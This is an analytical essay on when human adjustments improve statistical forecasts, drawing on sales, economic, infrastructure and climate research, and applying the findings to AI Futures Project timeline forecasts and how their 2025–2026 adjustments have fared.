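Earlier experiments had shown that people with a reliable statistical forecast of sales often changed it in response to random ups and downs. In *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000), Paul Goodwin looked for a way to discourage harmful changes while keeping useful ones. He made the statistical forecast the default, and participants who wanted a different number had to request the change explicitly and give a reason. They made fewer harmful changes but remained about as willing to make changes when these were needed.

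The procedure would be easy to adopt for timeline models, and the AI Futures forecasters already publish reasons for many of their adjustments. It would probably help less than it did in the laboratory, because a timeline forecaster can always write "unknown unknowns", whereas a sales forecaster has to name a specific event, such as a promotion, or admit to having none in mind. A stricter rule would therefore also require forecasters to justify the size of the adjustment.

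### The wish to adjust

People are more willing to use a model's forecasts when they can adjust them, even slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey paid people to predict students' percentile scores on a mathematics test. Participants could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust each prediction by up to ten percentiles.

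A second experiment varied how far people could adjust the model's predictions. Roughly 70% chose the model whether the limit was ten percentiles, five or two, compared with about half when they could change nothing. People seem to have wanted some control over the result, since a larger limit should have been more attractive if they had wanted to correct particular mistakes.

The people who could adjust the model earned more because more of them used it instead of their own worse predictions. This suggests that a small adjustment can be worth allowing if the forecaster would otherwise ignore the model, but it doesn't show that the adjustments improved the model's forecasts. Almost every timeline forecaster adjusts their model. This is little evidence that the models need adjusting, because people want to adjust models whether or not they have found a flaw.

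In nine studies with 4,820 participants, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020, *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*) found that the harder an outcome was to predict, the less willing people were to use even the best available algorithm. They preferred whatever method seemed to have a chance of being almost exactly right, even if it was worse on average. The arrival date of an AI milestone is very hard to predict, so forecasters will probably favour their own judgment more here than they would for, say, next month's sales.

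### People working with AI forecasts

Since 2020, researchers have also tested people who get advice from AI systems. Schoenegger and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave 991 people six questions about future events. Some could consult a language model instructed to forecast well. Others could consult one instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates, and a control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. Both groups with the stronger models were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. The badly instructed assistant helped about as much as the good one, so the benefit can't have come only from copying good numbers. One unusual question strongly influenced the results, and without it the good assistant had a clearer lead.

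That experiment compared people who had more help with people who had less, and didn't establish whether leaving the machine's forecast alone would have been better. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) addressed this question more generally by pooling 106 experiments published since 2020. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but people's involvement tended to make the AI's answers worse when the AI was more accurate.

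Similarly, adjusting a timeline model should help if the forecaster's unaided judgment is more accurate than the model, but will probably do harm if the model is more accurate. The experimenters could compare the two by scoring each separately on the same questions. Forecasters can't do this for a milestone that has never happened, so they have to choose between the model and their own judgment without those scores.

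## Records from fields where adjusted forecasts have been scored

Some forecasters can score a model's forecast and the adjusted version separately, because they predict outcomes that recur every month or quarter. Manufacturers, retailers and economic institutes have kept both forecasts and compared them with what happened. British government departments have fewer railways and tunnels to compare, so they set the adjustment by a rule based on the errors in earlier estimates.

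### Sales forecasts in four companies

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 sales forecasts from a drug maker, a food manufacturer, a maker of household cleaning products and a retailer. In each company, software forecast each product's sales from its past sales, and staff from departments such as marketing and production reviewed the forecasts and changed some of them. For each product and period, the researchers had the software's forecast, the final forecast and the actual sales.

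*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, reports that staff changed 63% of the forecasts at the drug maker, 92% at the food manufacturer and 61% at the cleaning company. The retailer's staff changed only about 10%. Because the retailer supplied most of the data, the share for all four companies was 19%. The table gives the average error, as a percentage of actual sales, for the forecasts that staff changed.

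| Who changed the forecast, and how | Number | Software's error | Final error | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29% | 40% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 47% | 27% | 28% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32% | 65% | 51% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 41% | 29% | 21% |

Downward changes made the forecasts much more accurate, and upward changes made them less accurate on average. At the manufacturers, upward changes slightly reduced the median error, from 20% to 18%, but a minority of very bad ones caused most of the loss in average accuracy.

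Together, the manufacturers' changes reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, calculated that banning upward changes would have increased this reduction to more than 20 points. That figure seems to count only the forecasts that staff lowered. Averaged over all the forecasts they changed, the reduction would have been about nine points, two and a half times what the companies achieved.

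Large changes also did better than small ones. When the manufacturers' staff raised a forecast by more than the median amount, sales exceeded the software's forecast 74% of the time. When they raised it by less, this happened 55% of the time, little better than chance. Fildes and Goodwin think people make large changes only when they have good information, such as news of a big order, because senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong. People seemed to make many of the small changes mainly to show that they had looked at the forecast. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that review meetings change more of the forecasts discussed early on, before people tire.

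The researchers blame optimism for the poor upward adjustments. Staff expected too much from promotions and price cuts, and their colleagues in sales encouraged them. They also checked whether staff had expected the right effect a month too soon, and found no sign of it.

The retailer's results understate how well its staff could forecast, because the staff weren't always trying to predict sales. They often raised a forecast to the amount of stock that would rarely run out, and still called it a forecast. Kokotajlo added a year for caution, which could similarly lead readers to confuse a safer estimate with a best estimate.

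The best later check is *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), which pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to reduce accuracy, while large downward ones usually improved it. The researchers found only weak evidence that staff were using relevant information the software lacked, and staff often seemed to be reacting to irrelevant cues. Correcting the adjusted forecasts for their usual bias made them more accurate.

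The lesson from sales forecasting that carries over to AI timelines is to be more suspicious of an adjustment in the direction one would like. In a sales department, people hope for higher numbers. With AI, the preferred direction varies. An AI company's investors may hope for early automation, someone worried about its dangers may hope for late automation, and someone who has published an early date may want it to come true. "Downward" in sales therefore does not translate into "later" in AI forecasts. The sales record also doesn't justify making adjustments larger for their own sake. Doubling a change made for no good reason would only double the harm, and large changes to sales forecasts did well because the people making them knew something.

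Companies can learn their own bias because they have stored baselines and thousands of outcomes. The AI Futures forecasters have a baseline, because they have published both their models' dates and their own since 2025, but they don't have any outcomes for the milestones themselves.

### Add factors in economic models

Economists have adjusted their models for as long as they have used them. A large economic model consists of many equations, each with a constant term, or intercept. Suppose the equation for household spending has come out 2 billion dollars too low in each of the past few quarters. The forecaster adds 2 billion to that equation's intercept for the coming quarters and reruns the model. Economists call the extra amount an add factor or an intercept correction. The higher spending raises the model's forecasts of output, employment and tax revenue, so the forecasts remain consistent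 with one another. Changing only the final spending figure would lose that consistency, as happened when Kokotajlo's hand-adjusted dates put a more capable AI before a less capable one.

In 1990 Stephen McNees of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston obtained the published forecasts of four well-known forecasters and the forecasts their models had produced mechanically. Comparing economists who adjust their models with economists who don't would not have isolated the effect of adjustment, because the two groups use different models. The data covered 21 economic variables over about three years.

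The adjustment improved 62% of the 841 forecasts for one quarter ahead. It improved 57% of those for a year ahead and 58% of those for two years ahead, though these two figures rest on few independent outcomes. Adjustments helped most with short-term interest rates, where they improved 90% of the one-quarter forecasts. The forecasters could see current rates every day, while their models used quarterly data. Adjustments worsened 64% of the forecasts for imports, for which there was little reliable current information. McNees suggests that the forecasters could add more to their models' information about the present quarter than about later ones.

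The average also hides differences between people. At two years ahead, one forecaster's adjustments improved 65% of the forecasts and another's only 33%.

McNees then asked whether the adjustments were the right size, using the ratio

J = (published forecast − model's forecast) ÷ (actual outcome − model's forecast).

If J is 1, the adjustment exactly cancels the model's error. Between 0 and 1, it moves the forecast in the right direction but not far enough. Between 1 and 2, it moves the forecast too far but still leaves it closer to the outcome than the model's was. Above 2, it overshoots so much that the model's forecast was closer, and below 0 it moves the forecast in the wrong direction.

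| One-quarter-ahead adjustments | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 26% |
| Right direction, too small | 46% |
| Too large, but still an improvement | 17% |
| So large that it did harm | 11% |

A smaller adjustment would have been better in 54% of cases, even though most adjustments helped. McNees concluded that forecasters should keep adjusting their models but give their adjustments less weight.

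The same ratio can be applied to AI timelines. In December 2025 Lifland's model put the automated coder in late 2030, and he moved the date to mid-2032. If the milestone arrives after about September 2031, halfway between the two dates, his median will have been closer than the model's. If it arrives after mid-2032, the adjustment will have been too small. But one arrival can't show whether Lifland's adjustments generally help. Someone whose adjustments help 62% of the time would need about 70 independent forecasts to show that this wasn't luck.

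Judgment did better in Dutch official forecasts. Experts at the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB) adjust a large model's forecasts before publishing them. Franses, Kranendonk and Lanser (2011), in *One model and various experts*, re-created what the model alone would have forecast from 1997 to 2008. The model's forecasts were biased for a range of variables. The experts' forecasts were more often unbiased and were far more accurate, particularly at short horizons. The experts raised the model's figures more often than they lowered them, so upward adjustments aren't always a sign of wishful thinking.

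However, a biased model is easier to beat than a good one. In *Evaluating CPB's Forecasts*, Franses (2014) compared the bureau's adjusted forecasts for 1971–2007 with those of very simple models that predict each variable from its own past. The bureau's forecasts were significantly more accurate for seven of ten variables, but averaging them with the simple forecasts significantly improved accuracy for four of the ten. Franses suggested that the bureau's experts might do better to adjust a simple model instead of their large one. AI forecasters could make the same comparison by recording a simple extrapolation of the time-horizon trend alongside their full model's output and their adjusted forecast.

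### Why a correction helps after a break

Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, worked out when an add factor should help. They were concerned with structural breaks, which are lasting changes in how the economy behaves, such as the one after Britain changed its economic policies around 1980. A model fitted to the years before a break keeps forecasting a return to the old normal level, so it makes the same kind of error every quarter.

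The simplest case is a quantity that varies randomly around a fixed average, with variance σ². Suppose the average has recently shifted by an amount s and the model doesn't know. Its expected squared error is

s² + σ².

The latest error contains the whole shift, plus that quarter's noise. Adding it to the next forecast removes the shift but brings the noise along, so the expected squared error becomes

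2σ².

The correction therefore reduces the squared error if the shift is larger than the typical noise. If nothing has shifted, it doubles the squared error. Correcting by the average of the last n errors since the break adds less noise and lowers the squared error to σ² + σ²/n.

Clements and Hendry proved similar results for more realistic models and tested the corrections on British data. They fitted a model of wages, prices and unemployment to data up to 1979 and used it to forecast through 1993. The table gives the results for hourly earnings.

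| Correction | Average error, three years ahead | Spread of errors, three years ahead | Overall error, three years ahead | Overall error, one quarter ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9% too high | 3.7% | 9.6% | 1.7% |
| Latest error | 3.2% too high | 12.2% | 12.6% | 1.2% |
| Average of latest four errors | 4.1% too high | 8.0% | 9.0% | 1.1% |

The overall error combines the average error with the spread. Both corrections clearly reduced it for forecasts of the next quarter. At three years, using only the latest error removed most of the average error but widened the spread so much that the overall error rose. Using the four-quarter average reduced the overall error slightly.

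Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, compare such corrections to insurance, which costs money even when nothing goes wrong. They add that a correction sometimes makes the effects of a break worse, and that many corrected economic forecasts still failed. They also show that omitting an important factor from a model doesn't bias its forecasts while the factor stays at its usual level, because the model's constant already includes the factor's average effect. The forecasts become biased when the factor changes. This is a more formal version of Kokotajlo's argument that a trend already includes the effect of the obstacles that slowed it.

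Someone forecasting AI progress can use an intercept correction for the time horizon, which researchers measure several times a year. Suppose the invented model from the first section predicts a horizon of 16 hours and the newest AI reaches 32. The AI is one doubling ahead, so carrying that error forward brings the milestone four months closer. But METR's error bars are about a factor of two, so one such surprise could be noise. Four in a row would be much better grounds for a correction. If the AI was ahead because doublings now take three months instead of four, raising the starting point isn't enough, since the model will fall behind again. The forecaster has to change the doubling time, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did in early 2026.

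The theory doesn't support adjusting for a break that hasn't happened yet, such as a future shortage of training data. Forecasters base the size and direction of an add factor on errors they have already seen. Lifland's 18 months for unknown mistakes and data bottlenecks had no such basis, so it has little in common with an intercept correction except that both are adjustments to a model.

### Allowances taken from past overruns

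Railway and tunnel builders rarely repeat the same project, but governments have a long record of what such projects cost. Reference class forecasting uses that record to set an allowance for cost overruns. The forecaster chooses a class of similar finished projects, lists how far each exceeded its estimate, and then decides how much risk of an overrun is acceptable. The method grew out of work by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and Bent Flyvbjerg introduced it to urban planning.

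Suppose ten earlier railways exceeded their estimates by −5%, 0%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 90%. An extra 20% would have been enough for five of the ten, and an extra 50% for eight. A planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget therefore adds 50%. The British government calls this addition an optimism-bias uplift. Flyvbjerg (2004), in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, gives these uplifts for capital costs:

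| Type of project | For a 50% chance of staying within budget | For an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |

A railway with an estimated cost of £100 million would get a budget of £140 million if the government accepted an even chance of an overrun, and £157 million if it accepted one chance in five. Planners state their tolerance for risk as a percentage and don't alter the record of past costs to reflect it. A timeline forecaster could similarly publish a median as the best estimate and an earlier percentile as the date to prepare for.

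The British rules also cover how to reduce an uplift. In an example from HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, an unusual civil engineering project has an estimated cost of £100 million. The standard uplift for such projects starts at 66%, which brings the total to £166 million. The planners then identify a specific risk that would cost £30 million and spend £10 million to prevent it. They raise the basic estimate to £110 million and cut the uplift from £66 million to £36 million, because they no longer need to set money aside for that risk. The total falls to £146 million.

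Lifland's allowance for undiscovered mistakes had no rule like the Treasury's in 2025. Adopting one would mean deciding in advance by how many months each kind of correction reduces the allowance.

The table in HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* gives percentages for delays as well as costs. The delay figures are 1% to 4% for standard buildings and 10% to 54% for projects that develop new equipment. In December 2025 Lifland's 18 months added about 30% to his model's waiting time, which is near the middle of the range for new equipment. This match doesn't justify the 18 months, because the Treasury's figures measure how much longer projects took than their planners had said, whereas Lifland's model mostly extends trends that already include past delays.

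The uplift also depends on when somebody made the estimate. The Department for Transport's *Peer review of optimism bias research report* describes comparing final costs with the estimates at different approval points, since a detailed design leaves less to go wrong than an early sketch. Timeline forecasters have no comparable way to say how far along they are. The department has also revised its classes. Its *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020) added new data to the 2004 figures.

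### Whether the uplifts improved accuracy

Britain made reference class forecasting mandatory for large projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) studied 107 major projects and found that the average British overrun fell from 38% before the change to 5% after it. The probability of finishing projects within budget was 12% above target in Britain and 17% below target in the United States, which had not adopted the method.

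The fall from 38% to 5% shows that the estimates improved, which was the aim, but not that projects cost less to build. If a project estimated at £100 million costs £138 million, the overrun is 38%. Raising the estimate to £131 million would reduce the overrun to 5% without changing the final cost. The comparison with earlier projects is also weaker than it looks, because the government had discarded its records of them after six years and Park had to use the average from a 2002 review. This is a good reason to store baselines even when nobody plans to score them yet.

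Park also lists ways in which uplifts can backfire. Planners who know somebody will add 40% may submit more optimistic estimates, and managers given a larger budget may spend it. The second problem doesn't apply to timeline models, but the first could. A modeller who always adds a year at the end has less reason to worry about an input that makes the date too early.

Flyvbjerg and Kahneman disagreed about how well the method would work when planners understate costs on purpose to win funding. Flyvbjerg expected little benefit, but Kahneman thought it would still help if an independent agency did the checking, because it relies on past results instead of the planners' reasoning. Park's results fit Kahneman's view better, since political pressure on public projects is strong. AI forecasters lack the table of past results, and they usually lack the independent check too, because they choose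 their own allowances. They could easily arrange the check by letting someone else set the allowance before anyone runs the model.

### Choosing a class for a first-time event

AI has never automated a company's programming before, so one could object that no class of past cases fits. People make similar claims about much less novel projects. According to isurv's *Construction contingencies in infrastructure*, the planners of HS2, a British high-speed railway, considered it unique in size, scale and complexity and decided that they had to go beyond the standard guidance on uplifts. Their method still followed the recommended approach, in which planners start with the uplift at the upper end of the range for the nearest class and reduce it as they deal with particular causes of overruns.

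The best reply to the objection is that the reference class should consist of similar forecasts, so the event itself can be new. A forecaster who adds 30% to a model's waiting time is claiming that waits tend to be about 30% longer than forecasts made in this way predict. That claim can be checked against past forecasts even if the milestone has no precedent. For the part of the model that extends a trend, the relevant record is how far earlier extensions of capability trends were off after one, two and three years. For the part that lists missing steps, it is how late other technical projects ran against similar plans. A forecaster who refuses to name any class still needs some basis for the 30%.

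This reply supports using base rates more than it supports any particular number. The choice of reference class can reverse the adjustment: a forecaster who uses late engineering projects would add time, while one who uses past AI timeline models such as Cotra's might subtract it. A forecaster who can choose the class after seeing the forecast can therefore still pick the answer. Naming the class first removes some of that freedom. When reasonable classes disagree about the direction, the forecaster has a reason to widen the distribution without moving its centre.

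The errors that forecasters can measure are also mostly short-term. A perfect record of predicting next year's time horizon would do little to establish whether the required horizon is a month or ten years, the input on which Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed most visibly. Data on past overruns also come from finished projects, so they leave out projects that were never completed. Forecasters need a separate probability that the milestone never arrives, because adding a percentage to the waiting time cannot represent that possibility.

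### Widening a range without moving its centre

Climate scientists face a problem closer to that of AI forecasters, since nobody will be able to score a forecast for the end of this century for decades. In its Fifth Assessment Report (2013), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) took the range that contained the middle 90% of the climate models' results. For the highest of its main emissions scenarios, that range was 2.6°C to 4.8°C of warming by 2081–2100, with an average of 3.7°C. The panel kept these numbers but lowered the probability that the true value lay within the range, calling it only "likely", which the IPCC defines as a probability of at least 66%.

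If the errors follow a bell curve, the middle 90% extends 1.64 standard deviations to each side of the centre, and the middle 66% extends 0.95. This adjustment treats a 90% range as a 66% range, which multiplies the standard deviation by up to 1.7. The chance of a result outside the range rises from 10% to as much as 34%. The laboratory experiments on overconfidence suggested a larger correction, of 1.8 to 3.5 times.

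The panel did this because climate models can all be wrong in the same way. They share equations and sometimes code, and all of them may omit the same process, so people know less than the models' agreement suggests. The problem is worse for AI timeline models because there are far fewer of them, several have the same authors, and most rely on the same measurements of time horizons.

The panel also shifted the range when it had evidence about the direction of the error. For 2016–2035, it compared the models with recent observations and judged that some were too sensitive to greenhouse gases. It therefore set a likely range of 0.3°C to 0.7°C for those years, towards the lower end of what the models gave.

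A timeline forecaster could adopt the same rule now, since it needs neither past outcomes nor a comparable class. If a model gives a 5% chance that the automated coder arrives before 2028 and a 5% chance that it arrives after 2045, the forecaster would raise each to as much as 17% and leave the median unchanged. But the panel's experts chose the 66% by judgment, and no scored forecasts show that it is the right figure for climate models, let alone for AI timelines.

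## How adjusted AI forecasts have fared so far

No company has reached any of the milestones in these forecasts, so nobody can yet compare an adjusted date with the real one. The AI 2027 forecasters published their first adjustments in April 2025, and the twenty months of benchmark results, company revenues and revised forecasts since then give some idea of whether those adjustments went in the right direction.

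### One forecast scored by another

In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Lifland wrote that he was glad he had moved his forecast later to account for unknown unknowns. His model's median for the superhuman coder (SC) had been December 2028, and his own had been 2030, which he now thought "looks more right". He was comparing both dates with his current opinion, which came largely from a newer model by the same team.

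That opinion has changed a lot within a year. McNees's ratio, the size of an adjustment divided by the size of the model's error, shows how much the assessment of an adjustment depends on the date of the assessment. The outcome is still unknown, so the table uses later forecasts instead.

| Later forecast used as the outcome | Ratio | Verdict on the April 2025 adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025: Lifland's automated coder (AC) median, early 2032 | 0.5 | Right direction, too small |
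| April 2026: Lifland's AC median, mid-2030 | 1.0 | Exactly right |
| November 2026: superhuman AI researcher in 2027 (taken as mid-2027) | −1.0 | Wrong direction |

The milestones differ slightly, but not enough to change the last conclusion. An AI that can replace a company's researchers can presumably also do the company's coding, so SC should arrive no later than the superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

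The November forecast could be wrong too, in which case the April adjustment might look good again. SC arriving in 2027 wouldn't show that the April model was sound, because its known errors made its date too early. Lifland could have been right to distrust the model even if he was wrong to assume that the surprises would be delays.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

The forecasters' medians for human-level AI moved later for most of 2025 and then started to move earlier again. The table uses dates from the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts. The last row subtracts a year and a half, which is how far the group said its medians had moved in early 2026.

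| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Their coding forecasts moved by similar amounts. Between the end of 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's AC median went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project said that, over the previous three to five months, AI agents had improved at coding faster than it expected. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had also reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

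In 2025 the forecasters moved their dates mostly because they found mistakes in their models, and in 2026 mostly because AI improved faster than they had assumed. An allowance for modelling errors therefore looked wise in 2025, when the errors turned out to have made the dates too early, but it did not account for faster progress.

The time-horizon trend has been one of the steadier parts of the forecasts. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Lifland's April 2025 inputs were a first doubling time of 4.5 months, with each later doubling 10% shorter. Starting from one hour, they give about 48 hours after twenty months, while a steady 4.5-month doubling time gives 22 hours. The measured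 figure lies between the two, and METR's usual error bars of a factor of two cover both, though the set of tasks has changed. The 5.5-month doubling time that Lifland and Kokotajlo used in December 2025 now looks too long.

The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. Five days earlier, METR had estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues calculated that a 1.7x speed-up from AI put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

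All the authors now expect SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The authors also now give chances of 35% to 65% that AI will match top experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028.

If the 1.7x estimate is right, the August adjustments made the forecasts worse. Lifland had moved the AC date later, and Halstead had taken ten percentage points off the chance of AC by 2030. Kokotajlo had moved the date one month earlier, which was the right direction, but he had also become slightly more confident because three methods agreed. All three forecasts would have been better with wider distributions.

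The surprise should also have reduced their trust in the model. A forecaster who had 80% trust in it, and whose fallback forecast gave a speed-up of this size a 20% chance, should have at most 44% trust in it after seeing the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in the model, but they kept using it, discarding the simulated runs that didn't match METR's estimate. The remaining runs had a median of February 2027 for SAR, earlier than the July 2027 to mid-2028 of their simpler extrapolations. With Kokotajlo's August parameters, those runs were the most extreme 4%, where an error in the equations could matter most. When the group also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2x in May, the median moved later.

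Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind the revision. Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations thought much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3x to 3x. If AI's share is 80% across that range, the AI-driven part could be from about 1.2x to 2.4x. A speed-up near the bottom of that range would have been much less surprising.

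Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the AI-driven part of the speed-up is probably near the bottom of METR's range. Anthropic has almost certainly given its researchers more computing power for experiments, since more productive researchers can make better use of it. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling that computing power relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI's researchers were asked directly about such trades, their answers implied a speed-up of about 1.3x, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Multiplying this effect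 by that of the extra computing power gives about 1.4x, which is inside METR's range, though Tadepalli expects AI's true contribution to be somewhat higher.

The date depends partly on what is causing the acceleration. If AI is speeding up research, better AI will speed it up further, whereas growth in computing power is limited by how fast a company can obtain chips. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the revisions went in the right direction but put the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz also thought many people were making changes they should have made months earlier. That criticism would apply to Kokotajlo's decision in December 2025 to hold back private information that pointed to earlier dates.

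### Stretching a schedule to fit the record

One published adjustment gets its size from a record of predictions. AI 2027 describes month by month what its authors thought might happen, including figures for benchmarks, revenue and computing power. The authors compare these with events, estimate how fast reality is moving relative to the story, and stretch the rest of the schedule accordingly:

stretched wait = wait in the scenario ÷ pace.

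The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in early 2026, was the first to grade the AI 2027 scenario. It estimated that real progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. The scenario takes 21 months to get from April 2025 to automated coding, and the table shows how long this would take at different paces.

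| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Months from April 2025 | Coding automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Early 2026, lowest average over categories | 36 | April 2028 |
| 60% | August 2026, Kokotajlo's slower alternative | 35 | March 2028 |
| 65% | Early 2026, headline figure | 32 | December 2027 |
| 75% | August 2026, Kokotajlo's main figure | 28 | August 2027 |
| 84% | Early 2026, median over individual predictions | 25 | May 2027 |
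| 90% | August 2026, top of the range | 23 | March 2027 |

This has several advantages over adding a year for caution. The predictions were published before the events, anyone can repeat the division, and the adjustment shrinks or grows as the evidence changes. The adjustment could also have made the forecast earlier than the scenario.

The estimate of the pace still depends on judgment. In early 2026, averaging over categories gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the fifteen individual predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The authors preferred categories so that computing power wouldn't dominate the result. That reason is sensible, but using the highest of these figures instead of the lowest shifts the forecast date for automated coding by eleven months.

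A mistake in the graph published with AI 2027 also makes the result depend on the baseline used. METR's time horizon at 80% reliability was growing at 66% of the pace on that graph, which is well behind schedule. Compared with a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates, the pace was 104%, which is slightly ahead.

The set of predictions has also changed. In the scenario, AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what was predicted. In August the group removed the old benchmark predictions, which probably raised the average, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which may have lowered it. It kept a prediction about public concern, its biggest miss, even though a survey of what worries Americans is weak evidence of how fast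 AI is improving.

In early 2026 the authors expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved the start of the stretched schedule from late 2027 to mid-2028. In August they stretched the schedule at 75% but also left out this correction, and got mid-2027, roughly a year earlier. The better grade explains only about four months of that difference, and the missing correction explains most of the rest.

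Kokotajlo gave the method little weight in practice. His simplified model put automated coding in about May 2028, nine months after the stretched date of August 2027, but he moved his forecast only one month. If the full model's date was similar, he gave the method a weight of about a tenth. Some caution was reasonable because the two methods overlap. The grades use time horizons, revenue and AI's effect on research speed, and the model uses measures closely related to all three.

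The grades also provide a rough check on the April 2025 forecasts. The runs used for grading time horizons reached SC in March 2027, 23 months after publication. A forecast of December 2028, 44 months after publication, implies 23/44, or 52%, of the pace in those runs. The table treats forecasts that give only a year as referring to the middle of that year.

| Forecaster | Pace implied by the model's median | Pace implied by the adjusted median |
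|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 85% | 59% |
| Lifland | 52% | 37% |
| FutureSearch | 28% | 22% |

Lifland's and FutureSearch's models already implied slower progress than any of the published grades, and their adjustments widened the gap. Jurkovic's adjusted date fits the first grade better, but the model's date fits the August range better. These comparisons assume that the pace stays constant until SC arrives. Lifland and FutureSearch may have expected the early steps to go roughly on schedule and the later ones to take much longer, which is consistent with events so far.

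The pace has already been unsteady. In August, AI's effect on the speed of research was further behind schedule than the other measures. In November, Lifland and colleagues thought this effect was five months ahead. That would be 126% of the scenario's pace, reaching in 19 months what the scenario reaches in 24. Stretching the whole schedule by one number works badly when a quantity goes from well behind to well ahead within a few months.

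### How other forecasters missed

Forecasts by larger groups show whether AI 2027's authors were unusual. At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey run by AI Digest, and Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results at the end of the year. The last column below divides the actual change by the predicted change, so 100% means a correct forecast. The starting scores are those from after OpenAI announced its o3 model, although some people answered before the survey was updated with them.

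| Quantity | Start | Median forecast | Result | Share of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
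| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 227% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

The benchmark forecasts were good on the whole, with no consistent bias towards slow progress. The revenue forecast was far too low, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. But even from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, revenue grew 4.8x in a year, while many people had expected it to grow 2-3x.

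The Cybench error shows how a plausible adjustment can go wrong. Many respondents lowered their forecasts because they thought AI companies would avoid reporting high cybersecurity scores, which would attract scrutiny. The companies reported high scores anyway. Other respondents justified low forecasts by the benchmark's difficulty and did not extend its trend.

The respondents were not typical forecasters, as half of them expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from a wider range of people over 18 months. Superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

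Todd predicted faster AI progress than most forecasters but still underestimated it. In August 2025, Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had $100 billion by July.

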